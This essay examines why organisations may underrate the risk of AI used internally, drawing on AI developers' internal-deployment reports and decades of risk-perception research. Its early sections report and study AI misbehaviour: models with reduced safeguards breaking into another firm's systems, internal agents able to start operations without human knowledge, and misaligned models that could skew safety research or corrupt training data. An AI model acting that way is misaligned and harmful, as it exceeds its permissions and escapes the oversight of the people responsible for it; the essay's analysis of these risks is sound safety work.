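# Why organisations misjudge the risk of the AI they use internally

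## What internal AI use is and why it is assumed to be safe

Internal deployment means using an AI system for real work or testing only inside the organisation that runs it, whether that organisation built the system or bought it. External deployment means making a system available to customers or the public. A bank deploys AI internally when it gives its lawyers a program for reading contracts, and externally when it puts a chatbot on its website. Many organisations treat internal use as safer and check it less. One possible reason, suggested by research on risk perception (how people and groups judge danger), is that people see less danger in things they feel they control and in things that nothing brings to their attention. This explanation is plausible, but it combines several claims about organisations, human judgement and AI, and each needs its own evidence.

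### Office tools and unreleased models

In an ordinary organisation, such as an insurer or a hospital, staff use AI in their own departments, and most of it is sold by another company. *Gen AI in corporate functions*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey from around January 2025, found that 36% of respondents in IT had put generative AI to use, compared with about a quarter in human resources and legal work and 6% of finance leaders. Those figures are nearly two years old and probably far too low now. The trade publication PYMNTS reports that financial services and insurance firms most commonly use AI for back-office work that customers never directly see, with 65% using it to decide when to book income and 60% to judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Some of this work belongs to the control functions, the departments that check the rest of an organisation, such as internal audit, compliance,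 risk and fraud detection.

Internal deployment looks very different at AI developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general AI models. Developers use their own models, including ones that nobody outside the company can buy. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), published by the safety organisation Apollo Research, is the fullest early account of this practice. It defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization", and excludes ordinary off-the-shelf AI on the ground that such AI is mostly too limited to do severe harm.

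*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead defines internal use by the task. It counts any model that does privileged work inside a developer, such as doing AI research, making training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can use the same model. The difference between the two definitions matters less if one counts systems rather than models. A model that is sold as a chatbot and also used on its developer's code, with permission to change it, is part of two systems, one external and one internal.

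Stix and colleagues describe three ways in which a developer's internal system may differ from the product that customers get.

AI used internally may have fewer safeguards than AI released to the public. Safeguards are measures that limit or watch what an AI system does, such as filters, monitoring and access limits. Staff can start using a model before its developers have added them. Staff also have a reason to want safeguards off, because they tend to make a model less capable. Fear of public embarrassment pushes a company to polish its products, but this pressure is weaker for internal use. The clearest case is the "helpful-only" model, which complies with any request, including harmful ones. Developers use such models in research and don't release them to the public.

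An internal system may also have wider permissions than a customer's chatbot, which answers questions. It may read the company's code and research, write new code, and run that code on the company's own machines. When Stix and colleagues wrote, a human engineer usually approved an AI's code before it took effect, but they doubted that engineers could keep this up as the volume grew.

The last difference is that developers use their models to prepare data, write training software and run experiments for the next models. A better model then speeds up the making of its successor, which speeds up the one after. Errors can also pass from one model to the next. According to Charnock and colleagues, a model used this way that had the wrong goals, or that an intruder had tampered with, could skew safety research, plant weaknesses in code, or corrupt the data used to train later models.

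Much of this was conjecture in April 2025, as Stix and colleagues acknowledged. They knew of no public evidence on what permissions internal systems had, and they had only a handful of examples of how long models were used internally before release. One was GPT-4, which OpenAI's staff had for six months before its release. Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues have since reported, in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, that Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, OpenAI admits that models running with reduced safeguards in internal tests broke into another firm's systems.

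### Who assumes that internal use is safe

In January 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, objected to "treating undeployed AI systems as completely safe". METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* traces this habit to consumer product testing. Manufacturers crash-test cars and check toys for choking hazards before sale because the danger falls on the buyer, so an unsold product harms no one. AI developers adopted the same timetable and scheduled their main safety tests just before release.

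Developers' own documents still show traces of the assumption. The risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 applies to models the company has deployed externally. It covers internally deployed models only "in some cases" and only for the risk of evading oversight. But when developers were asked for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) what safety testing they required before broad internal use, their answers ranged from no formal requirements to the same effort as for a public release.

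By late 2026 the leading developers explicitly rejected the assumption. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told the news site Axios, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, includes separate protections for internal deployment. Yet the assumption has also returned in a new form. The same Axios story, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), describes a debate at both companies about whether to stop releasing their strongest models and use them only internally.

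The assumption that internal AI use is safe is harder to document for ordinary organisations, because adoption figures show where firms use AI but not how dangerous they think it is. PYMNTS attributes the popularity of back-office AI to the tasks themselves, which have clear rules and verifiable results. If that is right, those firms may have had a good reason to choose internal uses.

### Perceived danger and real danger

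Risk is how likely harm is and how bad it would be. Risk perception is how great people think that risk is. A misjudgement is a gap between the perceived risk and the best available estimate of the risk. A bad outcome alone does not show that someone misjudged the risk. A manager who estimated a 5% chance of a serious failure each year may have been right even if the failure then happened. Likewise, a year without a failure does not prove that a low estimate was correct.

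So a misjudgement shows up only against a benchmark, and the claim about internal AI needs two benchmarks, because it is a comparison. Write P for the perceived risk and R for the best estimate. The claim is then

P(internal) / P(external) < R(internal) / R(external).

Suppose the best estimate of the risk of serious harm in a year is 4% for a public system and 3% for an internal one. Managers who guess 2% and 1.5% underestimate both risks, but they have no particular bias about internal use, because they still put the internal risk at three-quarters of the public one. Managers who guess 4% and 1% do have that bias, because they correctly judge the internal system to be safer but overestimate the difference.

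Benchmarks of this kind, such as an error rate measured on real cases or a good audit, are scarce. For AI developers the nearest thing is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave outside assessors access to their most capable internal models. The assessors studied agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as code, files or the web. They concluded that internal agents could plausibly start small operations without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them hard to shut down. The report estimates R for internal use in only one month, and METR expected the danger to grow substantially in the months after. To show that managers at those companies misjudged the risk, one would also need to know what they believed at the time.

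### The explanation in four premises

The explanation from risk perception runs as follows.

1. The control premise: organisations feel more control over AI they use themselves than over AI they offer to others.
2. The salience premise: internal use is less salient to leaders and outsiders.
3. The perception premise: felt control and low salience lower perceived danger.
4. The danger premise: the real danger of internal use is not lower to match.

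Felt control is the belief that one can steer the outcome once exposed to a hazard, whether or not one can. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, give a developer's grounds for this belief: the company runs the whole environment, and the users are employees, not anonymous strangers. Some of this control is real, because an employer knows who its users are, can discipline them and can switch the system off. But Kwon and Casper also point out that an employee with the right permissions can rewrite the instructions that govern an internal system, deliberately or by mistake, which few customers can do. Felt control is also distinct from volition, which means having chosen the exposure. A clerk whose employer brings in an AI tool did not choose it, but may still feel fully in charge of it.

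Salience is how strongly a hazard draws attention, for example through complaints, incidents or news. Public systems draw attention because users report faults, outside researchers test them, journalists write about them and competitors analyse them. Kwon and Casper find no such signals from internal systems. Outsiders learn what the company decides to tell them, and the law, which covers internal use only in part, does not fill the gap. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* criticises policymakers for debating chatbots and deepfakes while the strongest models run out of sight. Engineers may be much more aware of these models than legislators are. More than two dozen people spoke to Mills about unreleased models, and many were badly worried, so at companies that develop AI, the salience premise probably applies to executives and outsiders but not to staff.

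Salience differs from observability, which is whether anyone can see the harmful process at all. People may fear a hazard more because they know it is invisible, as with an odourless gas. The explanation therefore holds only if people do not think about internal AI. If they think about it and know that they cannot see inside it, they might fear it more.

The perception premise is a general claim about human judgement, not about AI. One half of it could be true without the other. For example, feeling in control might calm people even if low salience does not.

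The claim that organisations misjudge the risk depends on the danger premise. The other three premises alone would show only that organisations see less danger in internal use, and the organisations might be right. METR argues that a powerful model can hurt people who never use it. Before the developer has sold anything, thieves can steal the model, an employee can misuse it, and an agent can pursue goals that nobody gave it. Internal use does remove one large source of harm, malicious customers, and METR accepts that testing before release prevents a good deal of the damage they would do. The premise is only that the difference in danger between internal and external use is smaller than organisations think.

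### An invented example: the chatbot and the applicant ranking

A hypothetical retail chain has two AI systems. A chatbot on its website answers questions about deliveries and refunds. The other system reads job applications and ranks them, and recruiters interview people from the top of the list. All the numbers below are invented.

| | Public chatbot | Applicant-ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | Customers | The firm's recruiters |
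| Whom an error harms | The customer, who loses time or money; the firm, which pays refunds | The applicant, who loses a chance at a job; the firm, which misses a good worker |
| Who would notice | The customer, who can compare the answer with what happens | Almost nobody: recruiters seldom read the bottom of the list, and applicants see only a rejection |
| Who could stop it | The customer, by ringing the shop; the firm, by taking the chatbot down | The recruiters or their manager, if they had a reason to; the applicant cannot |

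Suppose the chatbot gives 400 harmful answers in a year and 60 customers complain. The ranking tool wrongly marks people down for career gaps and ranks 40 good applicants too low. One of them asks for an explanation, and a recruiter finds the mistake. The detection rate, the share of harmful events that the organisation notices, is 15% for the chatbot and 2.5% for the ranking tool. Managers are right that the chatbot errs more often, but they see a ratio of 60 to 1 when the true ratio is 10 to 1, so they overstate the difference sixfold. A lost job is also usually worse than a late refund.

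A near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, would not necessarily correct an organisation's misjudgement of the risk. If a recruiter happens to look through the applicants an AI tool rejected and reinstates one, the firm may take this as a warning about the tool or as proof that its recruiters catch the tool's mistakes.

The recruiters' sense of control is sincere, since they can overrule any ranking they look at. But the tool is "internal" only in the sense that its users work for the organisation, and the person harmed by an error is outside it. The same is true of a loan applicant whose bank uses AI to assess credit risk and, on METR's argument, of the public when an AI developer tests a dangerous model on its own premises. It is not true of every office tool. If a program garbles the minutes of a staff meeting, the error affects the people who attended, and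 they will probably notice it.

### Which evidence bears on which premise

Surveys in which people rate hazards provide only correlational evidence on the perception premise. They can show that people rate hazards as mild when they feel they control them. Experiments can test whether one causes the other, because an experimenter can give control to only some participants, or draw only one group's attention to a hazard, while keeping the danger the same.

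Most such research deals with individuals and with hazards other than AI. Studies of managers and organisations bear on the control and salience premises, because they can show whether managers feel in control of their own organisation's systems and what reaches their attention. Laws and company policies also bear on the salience premise, since they show what their drafters thought worth watching, but a drafter can leave out internal use for reasons other than thinking it safe.

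Testing the danger premise requires records of harm from AI in personnel, legal and control functions, and from AI developers' use of their own models. These records have the same problem as the example. Where detection rates are low, few incidents are recorded, so a short list of incidents is weak evidence of safety. Evidence about incentives is needed for a different purpose, to test whether the premises explain a company's behaviour. A company that sees the danger and accepts it for faster research or lower costs may behave just like one that does not see it. In that case, all four premises could be true without being the reason for what the company does.

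## Surveys in which people rate hazards

Research on how people rate hazards began as a response to a study of accident statistics. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr used American records to estimate how much risk the public accepts in return for a given benefit. He assumed that society had reached a sensible balance between the two by trial and error, so that the death rates of ordinary activities reveal what people will tolerate. He concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary hazards, such as food preservatives. Accepted risk also seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

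Later writers often repeated these fragile figures without Starr's caveats. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new lines to his data. The line for involuntary risks had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so that point's place on the benefit scale was arbitrary. Without it, involuntary risk rises with about the sixth power of the benefit, while voluntary risk rises with the power of 1.8. These lines cross, so the ratio between them is not fixed at 1,000 or any other value.

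Starr's study is also weak evidence about the effect of feeling in control. Skiers choose to be on the slope and also steer down it, so comparing skiing with food preservatives does not separate the effect of choice from the effect of control. Accident records show how many people died but not how dangerous people thought the activity was, so researchers had to ask people directly.

### How the surveys work

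In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) surveyed 76 people, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, about 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, surgery, handguns and nuclear power. Those who judged risk considered the chance of dying from each item and put the 30 in order. They gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a score of 20 meant twice as risky as that item.

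All the participants then rated each item from 1 to 7 on nine qualities. Eight were whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether death comes at once or later, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, whether it is new, whether it kills people singly or in large numbers, whether it inspires dread, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal. The ninth, control, was how far someone already exposed could avoid death or serious injury "by personal skill or diligence". This is very close to felt control as defined here, and the survey measured it separately from whether the risk was voluntary.

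Nine ratings for each of 30 hazards are hard to take in, and many of them overlap. Hazards that people call voluntary, for instance, they also tend to call controllable and well known. Factor analysis is a statistical method for reducing such overlapping scores to a few underlying dimensions, or factors. It starts from the correlations between the scales. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two things do not rise or fall together at all.) It then looks for a small number of factors that could have produced those correlations. With two factors, each scale is modelled as

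score = a × (factor 1) + b × (factor 2) + remainder,

where the scores are standardised and the numbers a and b, the loadings, express how closely the scale follows each factor. When the factors are uncorrelated, a² + b² is the share of the scale's variation that they explain. In the 1978 data, control had loadings of −0.83 and −0.24. Squared and added, these give 0.75, so two factors account for three-quarters of the differences in how controllable the hazards seemed.

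Two factors explained about 80% of the variation in the nine scales. Fischhoff and colleagues first called them "technological risk" and "severity". By the early 1980s they were using the names "unknown risk" and "dread risk", which Slovic kept in *Perception of risk* (1987). "Dread risk" covers lack of control, gut-level dread, catastrophic and fatal consequences, and an unfair spread of risks and benefits. "Unknown risk" covers how unobservable, new, delayed in effect and poorly understood a hazard is. Observability was not one of the original nine scales and was added in later, longer questionnaires.

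In 1978, control loaded mainly on the unknown factor. When Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the survey in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online, it loaded mainly on dread, at −0.88 (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016). Factor analysis shows only which qualities go together, not whether people also see controllable hazards as less risky.

### Control and perceived risk

In the early surveys, perceived risk had little to do with whether people could control a hazard or had chosen to be exposed to it. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, correlated perceived risk with each quality across 30 hazards, using ratings by 95 laypeople: League of Women Voters members and their spouses, members of a business club, and students. The correlation with perceived risk was 0.71 for likelihood of death, 0.68 for dread, 0.30 for catastrophic potential, −0.07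 for control and −0.05 for voluntariness. With only 30 hazards, a correlation weaker than about 0.36 could easily be due to chance.

Some of the average ratings that Fox-Glassman and Weber collected in 2013 help to explain why the link is so weak.

| Hazard | Perceived risk (least risky = 10) | Control (7 = controllable) | Knowledge of those exposed (7 = not known) | Dread (7 = most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
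| Handguns | 77 | 4.92 | 1.78 | 4.36 |
| Nuclear power | 64 | 2.19 | 3.59 | 5.28 |
| Smoking | 56 | 5.03 | 1.79 | 2.69 |
| Commercial aviation | 34 | 2.68 | 2.63 | 4.49 |
| X-rays | 20 | 3.52 | 3.89 | 2.49 |
| Home appliances | 19 | 5.03 | 3.85 | 1.78 |

Smoking and home appliances have the same control score, but people rate smoking almost three times as risky, presumably because they know how many smokers die from smoking. Other differences between hazards far outweigh any effect control may have.

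Fox-Glassman and Weber tried to deal with this by using regression, which estimates how perceived risk changes with one quality while the other eight stay fixed. Each extra point of control went with a risk score 14.7 points higher, the reverse of what the perception premise predicts. This result deserves little weight. The plain correlation between control and perceived risk, calculated from their published averages, is about −0.16, so the relationship turns positive only when the model includes the other qualities. Control and involuntariness also had a correlation of −0.80, so their effects are hard to separate. And the model estimates nine effects from 30 hazards whose riskiness only 33 people had judged.

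Comparing people is more useful than comparing hazards. If the premise is right, then among people rating the same hazard, those who feel more control should see less danger. Slovic and colleagues checked this for each of their 30 hazards. The correlation between perceived control and perceived risk averaged −0.09, so control accounted for less than 1% of the variation in perceived risk. The correlation was −0.14 for nuclear power, and for bicycles it was 0.10, which is the opposite of the predicted direction.

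These numbers are probably too low, because one person's single rating is noisy and, where everyone agrees about a hazard, there is no variation to explain. Even dread averaged only 0.19 in this analysis. A study of nuclear power by Gardner and others avoided the second problem by choosing 367 people who were likely to disagree, among them environmentalists, car-wash attendants and nuclear engineers. According to Slovic and colleagues, it found many of the same relationships between risk and its qualities as the surveys that compare hazards. The early surveys therefore give weak support at best to the half of the premise about control, but they don't refute it, because they were poorly suited to detecting a modest effect.

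### Hidden hazards and unnoticed ones

The unknown factor seems to be a bigger problem for the part of the premise about salience, because it suggests that hidden hazards frighten people. People rated some of the technologies they feared most, such as nuclear reactors and (in the early 1980s) genetic engineering, as highly unobservable and poorly understood.

The risk ratings only partly support this. The 95 laypeople rated hazards as slightly riskier if the people exposed knew those hazards well (a correlation of 0.24). In the 2013 data, too, hazards that scored higher on the unknown factor seemed less risky, and this effect was about as large as dread's effect in the opposite direction. Newer hazards, however, seemed riskier once the regression held the other qualities fixed.

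X-rays and nuclear power both expose people to invisible radiation, and the 2013 respondents thought that people exposed to either knew similarly little about the risk. Yet they rated nuclear power more than three times as risky, dreaded it far more and thought it much more likely to kill many people at once. Invisibility alone evidently does not make a hazard frightening. Laypeople may even underrate an invisible hazard that has become routine. In the earlier surveys, three lay groups ranked X-rays between 17th and 24th of the 30 hazards, while a group of experts, whose rankings generally followed annual deaths, ranked them 7th.

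Poor understanding of a hazard affects people's judgements more after an accident. Slovic and colleagues asked 78 students how much of a warning an accident that killed one or two people would be for each of 30 hazards. The answers correlated 0.71 with the unknown factor and 0.58 with dread. In a smaller study, 21 women rated how worried they would be by ten imaginary accidents. Their ratings depended on what the accident revealed about the hazard, not on the number of deaths. A bus that skids on ice and kills 27 people reveals little about buses, whereas a partial meltdown that kills one worker suggests that the engineers may not understand the reactor.

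A poorly understood internal AI system could therefore cause very little alarm until its first known accident, and then a great deal. An accident that the organisation misses or keeps quiet won't cause that alarm.

But the surveys cannot show whether low salience makes people feel safe, because asking about a hazard draws attention to it. Radon, for example, is a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and has no colour or smell. A householder who never thinks about radon does not worry about it. If a questionnaire then asks her how dangerous it is, she may worry because she could not detect it. Her rating would reflect the gas's low observability, but the question would have made the gas salient. High ratings for hidden hazards are therefore compatible with the part of the premise about salience but do not support it.

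There is some evidence that surveys can draw out concerns people wouldn't raise themselves. Threats to future generations seemed to matter to people when researchers included them in a list of qualities to rate, but Slovic and colleagues report that nobody mentioned future generations when Earle and Lindell asked open-ended questions about industrial plants. An executive might likewise rate an internal AI tool as quite risky in a survey without having thought about its risks all year.

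News coverage may also have affected the ratings. Between 1978 and 2013, private aviation, handguns, mountain climbing and skiing all moved sharply towards the "kills many at once" end of the scale. Fox-Glassman and Weber point out that an airliner crash, a mass shooting and avalanches had been widely reported in the months before their survey. They only speculate that this news caused the shift, and the two surveys used very different groups of people. The scale also covers only how many people a hazard kills at once, which is one part of how risky it seems.

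### Trust in whoever manages the hazard

People often have no control over a hazard and know little about it, and rely on someone else to manage it. A recruiter who uses an applicant-ranking tool may assume the IT department has checked it, and the IT department may rely on the vendor. How dangerous the tool seems to them could then depend on how much they trust one another.

In 2000 Siegrist and Cvetkovich asked 90 American students about 25 hazards. Students who trusted the authorities in charge of a hazard saw less risk in it, but mainly when they felt they knew little about it themselves. This suggested that people rely on trust when they lack knowledge. In *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge* (2024), Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues repeated the study with 1,070 people, who were either American online workers or students at universities in Germany and the Netherlands.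 Participants rated 33 hazards, including the original 25, on how risky each was for their country, how much they knew about it and how much confidence they had in the authorities regulating it. The researchers compared each answer with the same person's average so that generally anxious or trusting people would not distort the results.

Higher trust did go with lower perceived risk, by 0.16 of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of trust. But the effect of trust was slightly stronger among people who felt well informed (−0.18) than among those who did not (−0.15). This difference is tiny but statistically significant, and it is the opposite of the original finding. An organisation therefore cannot count on better-informed staff to rely less on trust.

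Pauer and colleagues also measured how much control people felt they had, and their results fit the perception premise better than the older correlations do. After adjusting for trust, people who felt one standard deviation more control perceived 0.11 standard deviations less risk. The link between trust and perceived risk was slightly stronger among people who felt less control. The researchers treat these results as exploratory because they had described this part of the analysis only vaguely in advance.

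The wording of the control question is another reason for caution. Respondents could say they had less control than they would like, the right amount, or more than they would like. Someone who is happy to leave surgery to the surgeon could answer "just the right amount" while having no control at all. The result may therefore partly reflect how content people were with their degree of control, which is different from believing they could influence the outcome.

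Internal AI may seem safe to managers because they feel in control of it, or because they trust the colleagues and the chosen supplier who manage it. An executive who cannot steer the system at all may still think it safe because she trusts the engineers who can. If managers did rate internal AI as milder than public AI, researchers could not tell from the rating alone whether felt control or trust was responsible. The distinction matters in practice because trust does not always make people feel safer. Pauer and colleagues note that people who trust an authority may see more danger when that authority warns them. Similarly, a respected internal audit department could make an AI tool seem riskier by reporting problems with it.

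### From society's hazards to an organisation's AI

None of these surveys asked about AI. The closest item is social media, one of the 33 hazards in the 2024 study. Respondents encountered it more often than any other hazard, felt they knew more about it than about anything except smoking, and felt more control over it than over most of the list. They still rated it as riskier than average, at 4.39 out of 7, and had less confidence in its regulators than in almost any others. People can evidently see a digital technology as risky even when they know it well and feel fairly in control of it. But social media is a public product with years of bad press, so it is a poor guide to how people would see a program that only the finance department uses.

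The surveys also don't distinguish internal from public use of a technology. They describe each hazard in a word or two, such as "nuclear power" or "pesticides", so respondents decide for themselves whether to think of, say, a nuclear plant's operators or its neighbours. Respondents judge the danger to people in general or to the whole country, not to their own employer. The older questionnaires defined risk as the chance of dying, which makes little sense for a tool that reads contracts or ranks applicants. Respondents, many of them students, answer as individuals with no budget to defend and no colleagues to overrule them, whereas decisions about internal AI usually pass through several departments. Surveys of managers come closer to that setting.

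Unlike experiments, ratings collected at one time cannot establish what causes what. People may conclude that they could handle a hazard because they already think it is mild, or something else, such as long experience without an accident, may produce both beliefs.

Researchers could at least measure the comparison directly by describing one AI system to a group of managers and asking them to rate its risk twice, once for use by staff and once for use by customers. Dividing the first rating by the second would give P(internal)/P(external) for each manager, and further questions about control and trust could show which of the two is associated with a low ratio. However, the ratings would only record what managers think of internal AI when asked about it, and many important decisions are made without anyone raising the question.

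## Experiments on felt control

Unlike ratings, experiments can show whether feeling in control makes a danger seem smaller. *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes an experiment in which patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can bring on intense anxiety. Experimenters gave them a dial and told them it could lower the carbon dioxide level. The dial did nothing, but having it reduced the patients' anxiety and panic symptoms.

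These patients clearly felt in control, but their anxiety is very different from a manager's estimate of how often a program will fail. Most research on how control affects judgements of probability has involved gambling and everyday misfortunes.

### Lottery tickets

The best-known experiments are in Langer's *The Illusion of Control* (1975). She defined the illusion as an expectation of personal success "inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant". She predicted that people would become overconfident in games of chance that had features of games of skill, such as choice, competition, familiarity or active involvement.

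In her second study, office workers bought $1 lottery tickets, which were cards with pictures of football players. Twenty-seven of them picked their own card. The experimenter handed cards to another 26, matching each to one that somebody in the first group had picked. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back and let the owners name their price. Those who had chosen their ticket asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96.

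The prize was the $53 collected, so each ticket was worth $1 on average. If sellers cared only about the odds, a price of $8.67 would mean they believed they had a 16% chance of winning, when the real chance was just under 2%. But people who had not chosen their ticket also wanted almost twice what it was worth, so the prices must reflect something besides perceived odds. Owners may have liked the player on the card, and may also have imagined how they would feel if they sold a ticket they had picked and it won.

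Langer's sixth study used ticket swaps rather than prices. Some participants learned the three numbers on their lottery ticket over several days, and others learned them all at once. On the day of the draw, they could swap their ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers over several days, 64% kept the original ticket, compared with 32% of the others. The first group was also more confident of winning. Fear of regretting a swap could still explain why they kept their tickets, but it explains their confidence less well.

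Later experiments gave mixed results. *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others), put the average effect at 0.62, which is moderate to large by the usual conventions. That average covers several ways of producing the illusion, the most famous of which is giving people a choice. The largest set of tests of choice, reported in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, found little evidence that it works. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) had expected a robust effect when they ran these 17 experiments, which had 10,825 participants and plans published in advance.

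In the first study, 794 people either chose three numbers from 1 to 6 or received three at random, and won 20 cents if the computer drew one of them. On a nine-point scale, the choosers rated their chance of winning at 5.49 and the others at 5.45. In the third study, people could bet part of a 50-cent bonus on a number, and both groups bet 21 cents on average. Choice also made no difference when the odds were hard to work out, when nobody knew them, or when participants picked from identical-looking chocolates. The measures were sensitive enough to detect a difference when choice really improved the odds.

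In some later experiments, the researchers hid a prize in one of several boxes. A minority of the people who chose a box rated it as more likely than the others to contain the prize. But when Klusowski and colleagues asked people both before and after they chose, they found that these participants had favoured that box from the start and had chosen it for that reason. Clark and Wohl accept this but doubt that it contradicts Langer, since people who play a lottery with their children's birthdays also believe in their numbers before they choose them. They think choice is one of several things that can strengthen a feeling that the game involves more than chance.

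A firm that has picked one supplier's AI over another's may be very confident in it. The box experiments suggest that the confidence probably came before the choice, so having IT assign the tool instead would not make the same managers more sceptical. These results are weaker evidence about people who operate a system, because a recruiter works with an applicant-ranking tool every day, whereas someone who picks a ticket can do nothing more to affect the draw.

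Early success may affect felt control more than choice does. Langer and Jane Roth found that people who won often at the start of a guessing game felt better able to predict its outcomes, which were pure chance. The replication database FORRT lists two replications of their paper, *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, from 2022. The first succeeded, with a smaller effect than expected. The second had mixed results but again found that early wins affected how well people thought they could predict. An internal AI tool that happens to do well in its first month could give its users a similar feeling of control.

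### Optimism about one's own future

Research on unrealistic optimism comes closer to risk perception than lottery experiments do, because it asks people about misfortunes, whereas a lottery puts nobody in danger. In a study published in 1980, the psychologist Neil Weinstein had 258 college students compare their own chances of 42 events with those of their classmates. The events included living past 80, owning a home, lung cancer and a heart attack before 40, according to *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)*. On average, the students thought they were more likely than their classmates to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones. Their optimism depended partly on how controllable an event seemed.

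In Weinstein's second study, students listed what they thought affected their own chances of eight events, and other students read the lists. The readers became less optimistic, though some optimism remained. This suggests that people know about their own precautions and forget that others take them too.

Klein and Helweg-Larsen (2002), in *Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias*, pooled 27 independent samples and found that the more control people felt over future events, the more they believed that bad events would happen to others rather than to them. The strength of this link varied with participants' nationality, whether they were students or belonged to an at-risk group, and how the researchers measured optimism. A figure from American students may therefore not apply to managers in a German bank.

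Optimism here is measured by comparison, so people can seem optimistic because they underestimate their own risk or because they overestimate everyone else's. In *Do Moderators of the Optimistic Bias Affect Personal or Target Risk Estimates*, Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd reviewed studies that asked about the two risks separately. Felt control seemed mainly to lower people's estimates of their own risk. Yet the few studies that also measured actual risk suggested that the bias as a whole comes more from overestimating the risk to others. Similarly, an organisation could have a low ratio P(internal)/P(external) because it overestimates the risk from its public products, while judging its internal systems correctly.

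Some of the optimism may be a statistical artefact. According to *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (2011), unbiased answers can produce the same pattern. Suppose that 80% of people have a 2% chance of some illness and 20% have a 17% chance, so that the average is 5%. Everyone knows their own chance and compares it with the average on a scale from −3 to +3. If the first group answers −1 for being 3 points below the average, the second group should answer +4 for being 12 points above it, but the scale stops at +3. The mean answer is then −0.2, so the population as a whole looks optimistic even though everyone is right about their own risk.

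A large survey during the COVID-19 pandemic suggests that felt control may contribute only slightly to people's optimism about their own risks. *Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking* reports that the roughly 8,700 respondents thought they were less likely than others to catch the virus, by 0.80 of a standard deviation. They were less optimistic about how ill they would become if they did catch it (0.35). They also felt far more control over catching the virus than over how ill it would make them. This difference in felt control helped to explain the difference in optimism, but accounted for only about 1% of the variation.

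Most of this evidence is correlational, and it concerns how people compare themselves with others, which is slightly different from the comparison at issue here. A company that thinks its AI is safer than its competitors' AI resembles Weinstein's students, but one that thinks its internal tools are safer than its public chatbot is comparing two systems it runs itself. The research does not directly predict the result of that comparison.

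### Choosing a hazard and steering it

Nordgren, van der Pligt and van Harreveld (2007), in *Unpacking Perceived Control in Risk Perception*, separated control over an outcome from volition, which means having chosen the exposure. In three studies, control lowered perceived risk and volition raised it. Volition had this effect through anticipated regret. People imagine blaming themselves if something they chose goes wrong, which makes the danger seem greater.

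This does not contradict Starr's finding that people accept greater risks in voluntary activities. Skiers may know that skiing is dangerous and accept the danger because they enjoy it.

People around the same internal AI system differ in how much they have of each.

| Person | Chose to use the AI? | Feels able to steer the outcome? | Expected effect on perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive who bought an applicant-ranking tool | Yes | Hardly | Higher |
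| Recruiter whose employer requires the tool | No | Yes, by overruling it | Lower |
| AI researcher who starts an unreleased model on a task of her own | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Job applicant whom the tool ranks | No | No | Neither effect |

On this account, the recruiter should be the most relaxed and the executive the least. This weakens the explanation from risk perception, which depends on leaders thinking internal AI is safe. The executive might still feel in control through the staff who report to her, but the experiments did not test indirect control.

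An organisation as a whole usually has both volition and control over its internal AI, and whether it sees more or less danger as a result would depend on the size of each effect. But organisations also choose their public products. Suppose, on an invented scale, that felt control lowers the perceived risk of an internal system by 3 points and that of a public one by 1 point, while volition raises both by 2 points. The internal system ends up 1 point lower and the public one 1 point higher. Volition raises both scores equally, so the 2-point gap between them comes from control.

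Launching an AI system publicly may feel more deliberate than using one internally. A public launch tends to have a date, a budget and somebody's signature. Internal use can begin when a few employees try a tool and others copy them, so nobody makes a decision they might expect to regret. If volition adds 2 points to the public system and nothing to the internal one, the gap grows to 4 points. But an executive who has staked her reputation on an internal AI project and leaves product launches to others may feel so much more volition about the internal system that the gap disappears.

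If this is right, requiring a named manager to approve each internal use could make the danger seem greater, even if the approval involves no technical checks. But the effect might not last. Regret is also one explanation for why Langer's participants held on to the tickets they had picked, so the same manager might be wary before she approves a tool and reluctant to give it up afterwards.

### Feeling in control and taking risks

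Psychologists also study the sense of agency, which is the feeling that one's actions cause what happens next. This feeling is more immediate than a considered belief about control, and experimenters can change it by altering how reliably or quickly something responds to a person's actions. Karsh, Haklay and colleagues (2021) did this with a balloon game in *Control Alters Risk-Taking*. In the usual version of the game, each pump adds to a player's winnings, but the player loses them if the balloon bursts.

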